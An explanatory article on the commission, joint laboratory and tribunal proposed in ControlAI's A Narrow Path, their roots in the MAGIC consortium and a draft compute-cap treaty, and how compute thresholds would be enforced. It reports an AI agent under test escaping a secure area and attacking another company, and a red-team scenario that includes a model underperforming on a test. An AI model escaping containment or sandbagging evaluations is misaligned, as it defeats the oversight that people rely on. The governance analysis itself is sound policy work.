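# The international institutions proposed in ControlAI's A Narrow Path

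## What is A Narrow Path, and what problem are its international institutions meant to solve?

*A Narrow Path* is a plan for preventing human extinction from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. The campaign group ControlAI published it in October 2024 and addressed it to policymakers. The second of its three phases proposes three treaty bodies: a commission to set and enforce limits on AI development, a laboratory that states would run jointly, and a tribunal for disputes.

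ControlAI is a non-profit that drafts bills, runs public campaigns and lobbies politicians in the UK and the US. Andrea Miotti is its founder and chief executive. It has fewer than 15 staff, but Miotti (2026) reported in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. Kamal Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that by July more than 125 UK lawmakers backed its campaign for governments to recognise superintelligence as a security threat. Backing that campaign is a long way from endorsing a treaty, so the figure is little evidence of support for the three bodies.

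Miotti, Dave Kasten and Tolga Bilge (2024) announced *A Narrow Path* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, on 7 October. A footnote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) credits the full document to those three and Newport. In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a later programme for getting citizens and lawmakers to act, ControlAI describes *A Narrow Path* as part of the groundwork.

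### The premise and the test

A Narrow Path starts from the claim that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than humans. It adds that developers cannot predict how intelligent an advanced system will be before building it, and can measure its abilities only poorly afterwards.

*A Narrow Path* asks what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years if AI does pose a risk of extinction. The response must also lead to a stable world, through coordination among states rather than one state imposing its will. Because the plan is designed for the case where the danger is real, a reader who thinks the risk is very low will find most of it disproportionate.

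A reader in the forum discussion of *A Narrow Path* checked the footnotes behind several factual claims that the introduction makes in support of its premise, and found that about half supported the claims. For the claim that recent history shows humans can create AI to rival humanity, *A Narrow Path* cites a March 2023 magazine article whose writer gave ChatGPT an IQ test. The reader thought the claim was likely true but that the article did not support it. Another claim relied on "reasonable" estimates with no source. The footnotes on expert and political concern gave better support, although the reader pointed out that a report by the firm Gladstone is far from the US government recognising the risk.

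One reply in the thread defended the authors, arguing that missing references do not show that a writer has stopped trying to describe the world accurately. Another was harsher than the original check and criticized a footnote that had passed. The authors had written that AI companies treat superintelligence as a matter of "when" and not "if", but one of the two sources was an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, and both sources hedged with phrases like "could arrive". The authors answered other comments in the thread but not these.

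The complaint is fair, but it concerns only the introduction to A Narrow Path. The reader who made it had not checked the three phases, and said the piece was about as careful as other policy advocacy. The design of the institutions does not depend on an IQ test. Still, a government would have to accept the premise before it gave up anything under a treaty, and a sceptical official would start with the introduction.

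### Three phases, and the rules of the first

The authors number the phases from zero:

- Phase 0, Safety, consists of laws and institutions that countries should set up immediately, strong enough to stop anyone developing superintelligence for 20 years.
- Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions so that those controls do not collapse.
- Phase 2, Flourishing, uses the time gained to build a science of intelligence, including ways of measuring it, and to engineer powerful AI that stays under human control.

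Phase 0 sets the rules that the later bodies would take over. David Wood (2024), in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, lists its main measures. Governments would prohibit AIs that can break out of their environment and AIs that improve other AIs at machine speed. They would allow deployment only if the developer has a valid safety justification. They would also restrict how generally intelligent a system may be, through separate licences for training, computing power and applications, backed by monitoring and enforcement.

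The Phase 0 ban on escape covers systems that are able to break out, whether or not they do. In July 2026, Ahmed reported, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent under test had got out of a secure area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agent was reportedly outside for a week before OpenAI noticed. The ban would have applied to this agent before it escaped.

The plan's safety justification requires AI systems to be bounded and predictable, meaning that a developer should be able to state in advance what a system can and cannot do and give good reasons for believing it. This is ordinary practice for bridges and aircraft but very demanding for AI because, as *A Narrow Path* itself says, nobody can yet predict what an advanced system will be able to do. Read strictly, the rule would keep many general-purpose systems off the market until the science of Phase 2 exists. *Red Teaming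 A Narrow Path* (Gideon Daniel Giftson T, 2025), an entry in a weekend-style research contest, came close to that conclusion while criticising the plan. It called the policies on AI capabilities technically unsound and proposed a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up, though Giftson T thought even this would not guarantee the 20 years.

The ban on AIs improving AIs drew the sharpest exchange on the forum. One commenter thought it not worth including, because it would do little against most additional threats and would prove either too unpopular to enact or too weak to matter. A co-author replied that the rule covers only "found systems", meaning AIs that developers obtain through mathematical optimisation, so it exempts handwritten code and therefore most ordinary software. Another commenter objected that ChatGPT is a found system, because its weights,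 the numbers that determine its behaviour, come from an optimisation process. Both points are correct. The definition exempts the software industry but covers almost all of the AI industry, which is presumably the intention, so the rule would still impose a substantial burden.

### Measuring AI by the computing power behind it

Licences "above a certain size" need a unit of size, usually the FLOP, which is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The total number of operations in a training run is a rough measure of the run's size. Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

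A compute threshold is a level of computing power above which a developer must report, obtain a licence or stop. Proposals set it at very different levels. *Keep the Future Human* gives an example limit for training of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, about fifty times what GPT-4 used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would begin monitoring training at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and ban it at 10<sup>24</sup>, a limit that GPT-4 exceeded by a factor of about twenty.

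Thresholds can also limit speed. Aguirre's example includes a cap of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second on running a system. A machine used for training at that speed would take about 116 days to reach the 10<sup>27</sup> total. Regulators would want figures for both a project's total computation and a machine's capacity.

Compute is easier to monitor than ideas because large training runs need large data centres, which inspectors can find and count. But one commenter said the main flaw of *A Narrow Path* is that monitoring large data centres does not easily stop improvements in algorithms. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a compute threshold that was safe when governments chose it becomes less safe every year, and someone needs the authority to lower it. A regulator can do this within one country, but doing it across many countries requires either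 constant renegotiation or a standing body with delegated power.

### Why national rules might not hold

A national ban binds only the country that passes it. *A Narrow Path* warns that geopolitical rivalry could undermine such bans, and a simple example of a race between two states shows how.

Suppose states A and B each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back. From A's side, score the outcomes like this: 0 if both hold back, +10 if A alone succeeds safely, −10 if B alone does, 0 if both do, and −100 for a disaster that kills everyone. The numbers are invented. Suppose also that A's government puts the chance of disaster at 20% if one state builds and 25% if both do, because two rivals in a hurry take less care. A second, less worried government might put the same chances at 5% and 6%. A's expected scores are then:

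| A's belief and choice | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| Worried (20%, 25%): hold back | 0 | −28 |
| Worried (20%, 25%): build | −12 | −25 |
| Less worried (5%, 6%): hold back | 0 | −14.5 |
| Less worried (5%, 6%): build | +4.5 | −6 |

The worried government does not want to build if B holds back. But if it expects B to build, it builds too, because B's building would already create most of the danger and staying out would also mean falling behind. So two governments that both fear extinction can still end up racing because each doubts the other. Verification (inspections, records or technical checks that commitments are being kept) could give them the assurance they lack.

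The less worried government is a harder case because it builds no matter what B does, even though two such governments would both be better off holding back. Inspection alone is not enough. An agreement would also have to change the scores, by punishing a state that builds or rewarding one that does not. What an agreement must include therefore depends heavily on what governments believe about the risk, which helps explain why ControlAI puts so much effort into briefing lawmakers.

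The claim that rivals take less care has support outside ControlAI. Wood expects at least some companies and military groups to cut corners on design and testing for fear of losing. Miles Brundage makes a similar case in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers. In the same collection, Kreps argues instead that speed could help stability. Speed might well stabilize a contest between two states, but it does not address the danger the plan starts from, a system that neither state controls.

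### What Phase 1 requires

A Narrow Path says that a stable system must not collapse over time. It has to withstand pressures including the rivalry between states just described and rogue development, which may come from a state that never joined or that cheats, or from a company or group outside any government's control. The system must also come about through coordination. A single power might well prevent superintelligence by forcing everyone else to stop, but according to the paper, this would carry its own dangers.

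The phases overlap somewhat. A reviewer of Giftson T's entry noted that Phase 0 already contains a treaty system, and agreed that states have too little incentive to join it. At a webinar that Wood chaired in November 2024, with Miotti on the panel, an audience member asked whether Phase 1 could safely wait, since one or two states or individuals might have entrenched themselves in control of the world by the time Phase 0 was complete. Robert Whitfield, who chairs the trustees of the One World Trust, answered afterwards in writing that work on Phase 1 can begin early, but that halting progress towards human-level general AI has to come first.

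Phase 1 would create three bodies. The International AI Safety Commission (IASC) would make the rules and supervise compliance. The Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) would conduct advanced AI research for the member states. The International AI Tribunal (IAT) would hear disputes under the treaty.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) comes up constantly in discussion of such bodies, as the model for inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, as Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the agency runs checks, called safeguards, that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. States that had already tested weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament, with no timeline, and not to share the technology. António Guterres, then UN Secretary-General, had expressed support for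 a similar agency for AI by 2023, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The comparison is awkward in one respect, because the treaty let a few states keep nuclear weapons while barring the others from acquiring them.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the model for shared research. Its member states jointly pay for machines that few of them could afford alone, and their scientists share them. Members can still do particle physics at home. A "CERN for AI" that is the only place allowed to do the most advanced work would differ from CERN because it would need an inspectorate to stop others from doing that work. Miotti and Akash Wasil (2023) had already proposed a version of this combination in *Taking control*, a year before the plan, with a Multinational AGI Consortium and a global cap on training compute.

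## How did the design grow out of the multinational AGI consortium, and what has become of it since?

Most parts of ControlAI's design had been published by the end of 2023, in four texts that appeared within five months. The first, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023), came out in July and grouped the jobs that an international body for AI might do into four model institutions. Ho, Barnhart and their colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, were comparing options rather than advocating one.

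| Model | What it would do | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and opportunities | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Political pressure; little existing science |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | IAEA; the UN's civil aviation agency | Getting states to join; keeping pace with AI |
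| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and give members access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading technology that can also do harm |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out safety research on a large scale | CERN; the fusion project ITER | Getting access to companies' models; drawing safety researchers away from them |

The names are confusing for readers of *A Narrow Path*. The commission in this table is a scientific panel that cannot make rules, while ControlAI's commission is much closer to the Governance Organization. ControlAI's joint laboratory, GUARD, combines features of the Collaborative and the Safety Project, and none of the four models is a court.

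Ho and colleagues suggested offering access to the Collaborative's technology as an incentive for states to accept limits on their own AI development. They also considered merging some of the institutional models, but only research and expert bodies with one another. They did not discuss having a single institution both make the rules for advanced AI and build it.

### One laboratory, and a moratorium for everyone else

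Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the consortium in October 2023, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but usually means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on development by anyone else.

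The three authors' case for a monopoly starts with the timing of oversight. They thought that someone has to watch a system's training and be able to abort it, because the system's abilities can improve rapidly during training. Some proposals of the period had auditors test a system once it existed, which the authors considered too late. They concluded that such close oversight requires a single central facility. This last step is the weakest in the argument, because inspectors could work in several licensed laboratories. The authors themselves allow for a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, with some loss of security and control.

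Member states would enforce the monopoly by controlling computing power. They would order cloud companies to block training runs above a set size (the paper suggests 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, well below what GPT-4 had used). Runs above a lower threshold would face national audits and reporting. Members would also track advanced chips and deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. This looked manageable at the time. The paper quotes an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, perhaps 30, could gather enough hardware to train a leading model.

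That number was likely to rise. According to research that Ho and colleagues cite, the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost $1 million in 2027. Hausenloy and colleagues recognized this problem and proposed that MAGIC lower its threshold over time. But each reduction brings more companies and universities under the ban, so the moratorium becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts.

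Inside the laboratory, researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. They would slowly increase capability if they succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. *A Narrow Path* admits that there is little evidence for safer designs so far and expects them to lose to unsafe ones in open competition, which it gives as a further reason for the moratorium. Publishing the laboratory's research could also be dangerous, because a technique that gets the same ability out of a smaller opaque model could make the largest opaque models much stronger. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

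The security rules resemble those of a weapons programme. Computers would have no connection to the internet, scientists would work in separate compartments under lifestyle monitoring, and leakers could face prison. The proposal gives Singapore as an example of a suitable neutral site. It cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep its secrets. This is a poor example, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

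Every state could join, although the MAGIC proposal envisions powerful states such as the US and China starting the project with a first group of supporters. Members would share scientific results first, since these cost almost nothing to pass on. If MAGIC later produced controllable general-purpose systems, members would share the economic gains too. Because recruiting staff from a wider pool would increase the risk of leaks, the proposal would let many states join the moratorium but admit few people to the most advanced research.

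The paper gives little detail on how states would govern the consortium. It contains no voting rule, governing board or dispute procedure, and it calls for "equitable" sharing without a formula. It also explicitly leaves aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible and what laws would enforce it. It offers only a plausible order of events, in which the United States and a few other countries adopt national moratoria that later become the basis of a treaty. These limits are reasonable for a short paper, but they left the hardest part of the proposal for later.

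### The compute cap and the draft treaty

Miotti and Wasil started on it the same month, writing *Taking control* for the AI Safety Summit that the UK was about to host in November 2023. *Taking control* recommends MAGIC, a global compute cap, and "gating critical experiments", which means requiring companies to show that a system is safe before they build it.

By then, MAGIC's proposed role had grown beyond research to include setting the compute limits, certifying the regulators who applied them, and maintaining a "kill switch" for halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use. Governments would hold drills, such as arranging with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

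The limits came in tiers. Above a moratorium threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, only MAGIC could build. Between that threshold and a lower "danger threshold", companies could build if they convinced a regulator that the extinction risk was acceptably low. Systems below the danger threshold were outside the scheme. Miotti and Wasil concede, however, that experts do not know how to demonstrate safety in this way. Until they learn, a strict regulator would have to refuse every application, and the danger threshold would in practice be the cap for companies.

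MAGIC would also revise the moratorium threshold as algorithms improved. The 2025 version of the paper reverses the risks of setting it too high and too low. It warns that a threshold set too low would let AGI appear outside MAGIC, but a threshold set too high would do that. One set too low would only delay some safe work.

Under the ambitious timetable, one major country would adopt a national cap and a kill switch, then draft a treaty. Another summit would consider the draft six months after the UK meeting, and most of the major AI powers would sign it by November 2024, a year after that meeting. No such treaty existed by then, and ControlAI had published *A Narrow Path* in October.

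There was at least a draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, from November 2023, sets out the following terms:

- **Article I** defines the terms, including human-level AI and superintelligence.
- **Article II** bans the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, for civilian and military purposes alike. It requires regulation above 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and bans human-level AI and superintelligence at any size.
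- **Article III** has the parties review the moratorium threshold every year in Geneva.
- **Article IV** commits states to plans for detecting and halting dangerous development, and to regular tests of those plans.
- **Article V** makes states report where their large concentrations of advanced chips are. They must also negotiate a protocol for independent investigators.
- **Article VI** commits them to negotiate an international agency that would verify compliance, research powerful AI and adjust the thresholds.
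- **Article VII** promises cooperation on sharing the benefits of safe AI.
- **Article VIII** sets up a hotline between leaders, duties to report danger, and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Article IX** commits the parties to negotiate an end to any AI arms race.
- **Article X** provides for a general conference at least once a year.
- **Article XI** leaves states free to adopt stricter rules of their own.
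- **Article XII** leaves disputes to negotiation, or to other peaceful means that the parties choose.
- **Article XIII** opens the treaty to all states and brings it into force 60 days after the second ratification. A state may withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.
- **Article XIV** makes the texts in six languages equally authentic.

A revision in 2025 names Miotti as the sole author. It keeps Articles I to XIII as they stood in the 2023 text.

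Article II is stricter than a cap on new training runs. It does not exempt existing systems, and since it covers possession and use, the parties would have had to switch off GPT-4. It also does not exempt an international laboratory, so the treaty omits MAGIC's central privilege. Critics of that privilege objected that a dangerous system is dangerous whoever builds it. The agency in Article VI otherwise looks much like MAGIC. It would combine enforcement with research, and the moratorium could end once the agency had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

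The treaty needs only two ratifications to enter into force. Norway and Chile, for example, could meet that requirement by themselves, and the race between the leading AI powers would continue as before.

### From one body to three

*A Narrow Path* divides MAGIC's work between the commission and the joint laboratory, and adds a court as a third body. The plan's executive summary covers international institutions briefly and gives no rules for membership or benefits, so the last two rows of the comparison are uneven.

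| | MAGIC (2023) | *A Narrow Path* (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | One body does the research; in *Taking control* it also sets limits and handles emergencies | The commission makes rules and supervises, the joint laboratory does research, the tribunal hears disputes |
| Exclusivity | Only MAGIC may develop advanced AI | The joint laboratory works under a ban on competitors |
| Who sets limits | MAGIC, in *Taking control* | The commission |
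| Who judges disputes | Nobody; the draft treaty leaves disputes to negotiation | The tribunal |
| Membership | Open to all states, with few people admitted to the advanced research | Cooperating states; no admission rule in the summary |
| Benefits | Members share scientific results, then economic gains | No sharing rule in the summary; the stated aim is powerful AI under human control |

The entry on exclusivity for the later plan is based on a comment in the forum discussion of *A Narrow Path*. The commenter described the plan's core as a variant of a Manhattan Project for intelligence, with more attention to long-term stability and a ban on competitors. That description would also fit MAGIC. The tribunal is the later plan's real addition, since neither the MAGIC paper nor *Taking control* includes a court.

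The order of events also changed, with ControlAI's plan putting prohibitions first and international bodies afterwards. Wood distinguishes restricting superintelligence to one organisation from pausing it everywhere until people know how to make it safe. MAGIC is an example of the first approach, and Wood uses the opening phase of *A Narrow Path* as an example of the second. Supporters of the single organisation argue that no pause will last, because better hardware and software will put the technology within reach of more and more groups, so a careful team should build it first. Wood prefers an order similar to ControlAI's, starting with a pause and keeping the single organisation as an option if the science of intelligence goes well.

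The announcement of the plan does not explain why its authors gave up the single consortium, so the reasons that follow are inferred from the weaknesses of the earlier texts.

The most obvious problem is a conflict of interest. Under *Taking control*, MAGIC would decide how much computing power everyone else could use, and its researchers would help judge whether its own next experiment was safe. A laboratory in that position has a motive to be stricter with others than with itself. The United States had this problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. The split created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose limit on cancer risk Miotti and Wasil present as a model for AI.

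Separate bodies can also have separate memberships. A state could submit to the commission's inspections without sending anyone to the laboratory, which eases the conflict between openness and security that Hausenloy and colleagues describe. Inspections could begin before the laboratory existed and continue if it failed or had to close after a leak.

The split has drawbacks too. The joint laboratory would probably be the first to learn that a new algorithm had made the current threshold unsafe, but the commission would have to act on the discovery. Ho and colleagues raise a related worry about their Safety Project, which is that researchers may understand risks best when they work close to the development of the most advanced systems. A regulator without such researchers would depend on the laboratory it was supposed to supervise. The split could also slow the response to an emergency. A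 single body with a kill switch can act at once, but a commission whose orders can be challenged before a tribunal may hesitate unless the treaty lets it act before challenges are heard.

A single consortium also offers states a simpler bargain, in which they accept the moratorium and get a share of the results. With separate bodies, states might ask for the laboratory's discoveries while resisting the commission's inspectors. The treaty could prevent this by making access to the discoveries conditional on accepting inspections. It would be harder to stop the same few governments from dominating both bodies, which would make the separation mainly a formality. On balance the split looks like an improvement, chiefly because no organisation should assess its own most dangerous experiments, but how much it helps depends on who appoints the people in charge.

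MAGIC is one of several possible sources for the joint laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists it alongside two others. One is a Joint AI Safety Laboratory proposed by Tolga Bilge, who later co-authored *A Narrow Path*. The other comes from the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), written by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols.

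CIGI proposes a set of institutions very similar to ControlAI's. One of its protocols could create a council for the main political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency to set and monitor standards, a joint laboratory, and a mechanism for settling disputes. In ControlAI's design, the commission would set and monitor the standards. Neither group necessarily borrowed from the other, since anyone who divides up the work of such a treaty is likely to end up with a rule-maker, a laboratory and some kind of court.

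The more important difference is what the laboratory may do. CIGI sorts AI into four tiers. Low-risk systems need no international rules, and higher-risk systems need a licence under common safety standards. Only the joint laboratory may develop and run very high-risk systems. Nobody may develop systems that pose an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist, and on a plain reading that includes the laboratory. MAGIC had no such outside limit. Its researchers would stop when they could not prove a system safe, but they would assess the proof themselves.

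### ControlAI's position in 2025 and 2026

*A Narrow Path* was still under discussion in 2025. Giftson T critiqued it in *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (Apart Research, 2025), which came out of a June policy sprint devoted to finding the plan's weak points.

In September 2025, Miotti reissued *Taking control*, which still recommends MAGIC and does not mention the three bodies. The revision drops Wasil's name and a citation to Wasil's work but keeps the proposals. It also still describes the 2023 UK summit as upcoming, so it is weak evidence that ControlAI had gone back to preferring a single consortium. More likely, Miotti was tidying up an old paper. Even so, ControlAI's founder now has two different institutional designs in circulation, and the older design is in the more recently dated paper.

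ControlAI's campaign has meanwhile centred on a simpler demand, a global ban on superintelligence. The change may be because the group spends much of its time briefing politicians, few of whom will have views on how a tribunal should work, though this too is an inference.

Others have continued to draft treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* aims to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until adequate safeguards exist. Its ban on training starts at the same compute threshold proposed for MAGIC two years earlier, which now allows more capable systems because algorithms have improved.

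It is unclear whether ControlAI still wants these three bodies. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, its later programme, treats *A Narrow Path* as groundwork, which falls short of renewing the demand for a commission, a laboratory and a tribunal. A global ban would still need a body like the commission to define the forbidden systems and inspect data centres. It would have much less need for the joint laboratory, because states can agree not to build superintelligence without agreeing to research it together.

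## What powers would the International AI Safety Commission have?

Andrea Miotti compares the commission to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Soon after the plan came out, Miotti said in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview (*Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*) that the commission would track the world's computing power, check that states enforce the safety conditions of Phase 0, and make sure every state has a licensing system. It would also let states monitor one another, and states that broke the rules would face sanctions.

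In this comparison, computing power corresponds to uranium, and only a few companies make the advanced chips that supply it. Miotti also pointed out that a warhead does harm only through human misuse or an accident, whereas companies build AI agents to act on their own, and a capable one could behave like an adversary. Inspectors who arrive after such a system has finished training may be too late, so the commission would have to do most of its useful work before then.

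A Narrow Path does not describe the commission's internal workings. It is unclear who within the commission would adopt a new threshold, whether it would employ inspectors or borrow them from states, and what it could order in an emergency. The powers over companies are much clearer and would belong to national regulators.

### What states would do for the commission

In *A Narrow Path*, the commission would deal mainly with governments. A national regulator could halt a training run or a whole project, permanently revoke a licence, fire teams and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, it could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

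A ControlAI briefing for lawmakers, separate from the plan, proposes that countries require a compute licence for any cloud company or data centre operating above 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, roughly the capacity of 100 modern AI chips. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Developers who build applications on a licensed model would also need a licence, with automatic approval if the application adds no significant capability.

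| Task | National regulator | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on computing power | Applies them through licences | Sets them for all parties |
| Monitoring | Oversees data centres and cloud companies | Tracks the stock of computing power across countries |
| Inspection | Checks developers | Checks that each state's licensing works |
| Emergencies | Can order a run to stop | Unclear |
| Penalties | Lost licences, prosecution, dissolution | Sanctions against states |

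*A Narrow Path* calls for cloud companies to be able to shut a model down. A commenter in the forum discussion worried that a company would be slow to use a switch that costs it money, and suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. The commenter added that the plan's "hardware-enabled mechanisms", meaning controls built into the chips, probably amount to the same thing. They may in the long run, but the company would hold the switch until those controls were ready, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* warns that they need more research and might require owners to retrofit or retire existing hardware.

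### A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations

Suppose a company fills a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the company gets 40% of that capacity. The cluster then performs 4×10<sup>18</sup> useful operations per second. Over thirty days, or 2,592,000 seconds, it performs about 1.04×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, half of what it took to train GPT-4.

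This run would cross the thresholds in the published proposals at very different points. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists several of these thresholds, including two from Tolga Bilge's draft treaty. Above the lower one, only a joint laboratory may train models, and above the higher one, nobody may. The paper also gives the EU's figure for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Two more thresholds come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California.

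| Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers | When the run crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>21</sup> | Regulation, in Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | 4 minutes |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | Monitoring, in MIRI's agreement | 42 minutes |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | Joint laboratory only, in Bilge's treaty | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban, in MIRI's agreement; MAGIC only, in Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* | 2.9 days |
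| 10<sup>25</sup> | "Systemic risk" rules in the EU | 28.9 days |
| 2.5×10<sup>25</sup> | Ban for everyone, in Bilge's treaty | Never (it would take 72 days) |

A regulator that relied on monthly reports would learn of most of these threshold crossings only after the run had ended. It has to check before training starts, as it would under ControlAI's licensing rules. A data centre with a capacity of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second is at 100 times the level that requires a compute licence, so the national regulator should know about the building, the chips and the customer before training begins. It could refuse the developer a training licence or, if the run had already started, order the developer to stop.

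A company that hides the run could still be detected in other ways. Chip makers could report their sales, and customs and financial records could show where the hardware went. Satellites and infrared cameras can find data centres, and electricity use gives some indication of what they are doing. The review ranks customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible method, followed by remote sensing, inspections and controls in the hardware. That order seems right for this case. At about 700 watts a chip, a cluster of 10,000 advanced chips draws some 7 megawatts before cooling, which is normal for a data centre, but buying that many chips is harder to explain.

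The company could also split the cluster into 100 sites with 100 chips each. Every site would have a capacity of exactly 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, so none would exceed the licensing level. When the podcast's host, Gus Docker, asked about training spread over many data centres, Miotti answered that slow connections between sites make it inefficient, and that an international system would monitor and sanction anyone who tried. The inefficiency is a weak safeguard if researchers are working to reduce it. A simpler fix is to count linked sites as one facility and add up all the computing power a single customer uses.

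### If the host state refuses

If the national regulator knows about the run but the government will not let it act, the commission could report the violation and call for sanctions. Miotti did not list the sanctions or explain who would impose them, and nothing in the interview suggests that the commission could enter the building and turn off the machines.

Docker pointed out that international law lacks strong enforcement. Miotti replied that the IAEA works fairly well, that the Biological Weapons Convention has kept the use of such weapons rare, and that the United States, China and Russia all adopted a ban on human cloning. These examples are weaker than they sound, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body, the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it, and the United States had no federal law against reproductive cloning when Miotti spoke.

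The IAEA is a better precedent, but its enforcement process is slow. It cannot close a nuclear plant. Its inspectors report to a board, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. The board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005, and the council first imposed sanctions 15 months later, in December 2006, whereas the training run in the example takes 30 days. A state could also contest the commission's finding before the tribunal, which would add to the delay unless sanctions applied in the meantime.

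This is where the most specific of Miotti's international proposals becomes important. The plan would cap the total computing power of each data centre as well as the size of each training run. Nuclear inspectors speak of "breakout time", the time a state would need to make a bomb if it abandoned its commitments, and the cap would create an equivalent for AI:

breakout time = operations needed ÷ (capacity × utilisation)

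With 100 chips instead of 10,000, the run would take 3,000 days, just over eight years. With 1,000 chips it would take 300 days, less time than the world needed to impose sanctions on Iran. Miotti called the cap "pretty high" but gave no figure. A high cap is easier for industry to accept but leaves less time to respond.

The formula also assumes that chips stay where they are. A state with 100 small data centres could move their hardware into one building, perhaps within weeks. To detect this, the commission would need to know where chips are as well as how many each site may hold. Miotti hopes that future chips will help by reporting whether a training run is authorised, whether the developer's licence is still valid and how much computing power the run is using. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is among those working on such chips.

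### A test of the design: China

The commission would have to rely heavily on national regulators, and a red-teaming study from Apart Research's 2025 sprint examined how they might fail in China. (Red-teaming means attacking a plan deliberately to find its faults.)

*A Narrow Path* asks for regulators that are adequately independent of political decisions. The study's author thinks this is unrealistic in China, where central government, local government and companies can all pressure an agency. In the author's scenario, a regulator starts by following the treaty, then makes small concessions, such as under-reporting one training run and letting a model underperform on a test. Eventually a laboratory is close to superintelligence, and the regulator either does not know or is helping to conceal it.

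One of the author's examples is the share offering that Ant Group, a financial technology company, planned in 2020. The Chinese authorities stopped the offering days before trading was due to start. This is good evidence that the state can halt a powerful company when the country's leaders want to, but it does little to show that regulation is independent.

The evidence on local government is stronger. During China's clean-air plan of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. This changed only when the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed them. Local officials could have the same incentive to protect AI companies, which bring growth, investment and prestige. Possible examples are iFlytek, an AI company with strong backing in Anhui, and the cloud computing centres of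 Guizhou. A commission that only read reports from Beijing would know even less about a data centre in Guizhou than Beijing knew about Hebei's emissions before it sent inspectors, which is a good reason to give the commission inspectors too.

Laboratories might also evade the rules without help from officials. The study describes a hypothetical laboratory that trains several models, each below the compute threshold and partly on grey-market chips, then merges them into a much more capable system. Its internal review board approves the paperwork. The author doubts that such boards would resist, and cites the retailer Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect user data while its internal oversight was too weak to stop it. It is uncertain how much capability merging would add, but counting a developer's training runs together would prevent most of this evasion.

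The main proposed remedy is to require competence and verifiability instead of independence. The model is China's civil nuclear sector, where IAEA inspectors work alongside two national bodies that sit within Party-led ministries. By most accounts the arrangement succeeds, but it is a limited precedent because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which facilities to open to the agency. A commission would miss the data centres that mattered if it saw only those a government volunteered.

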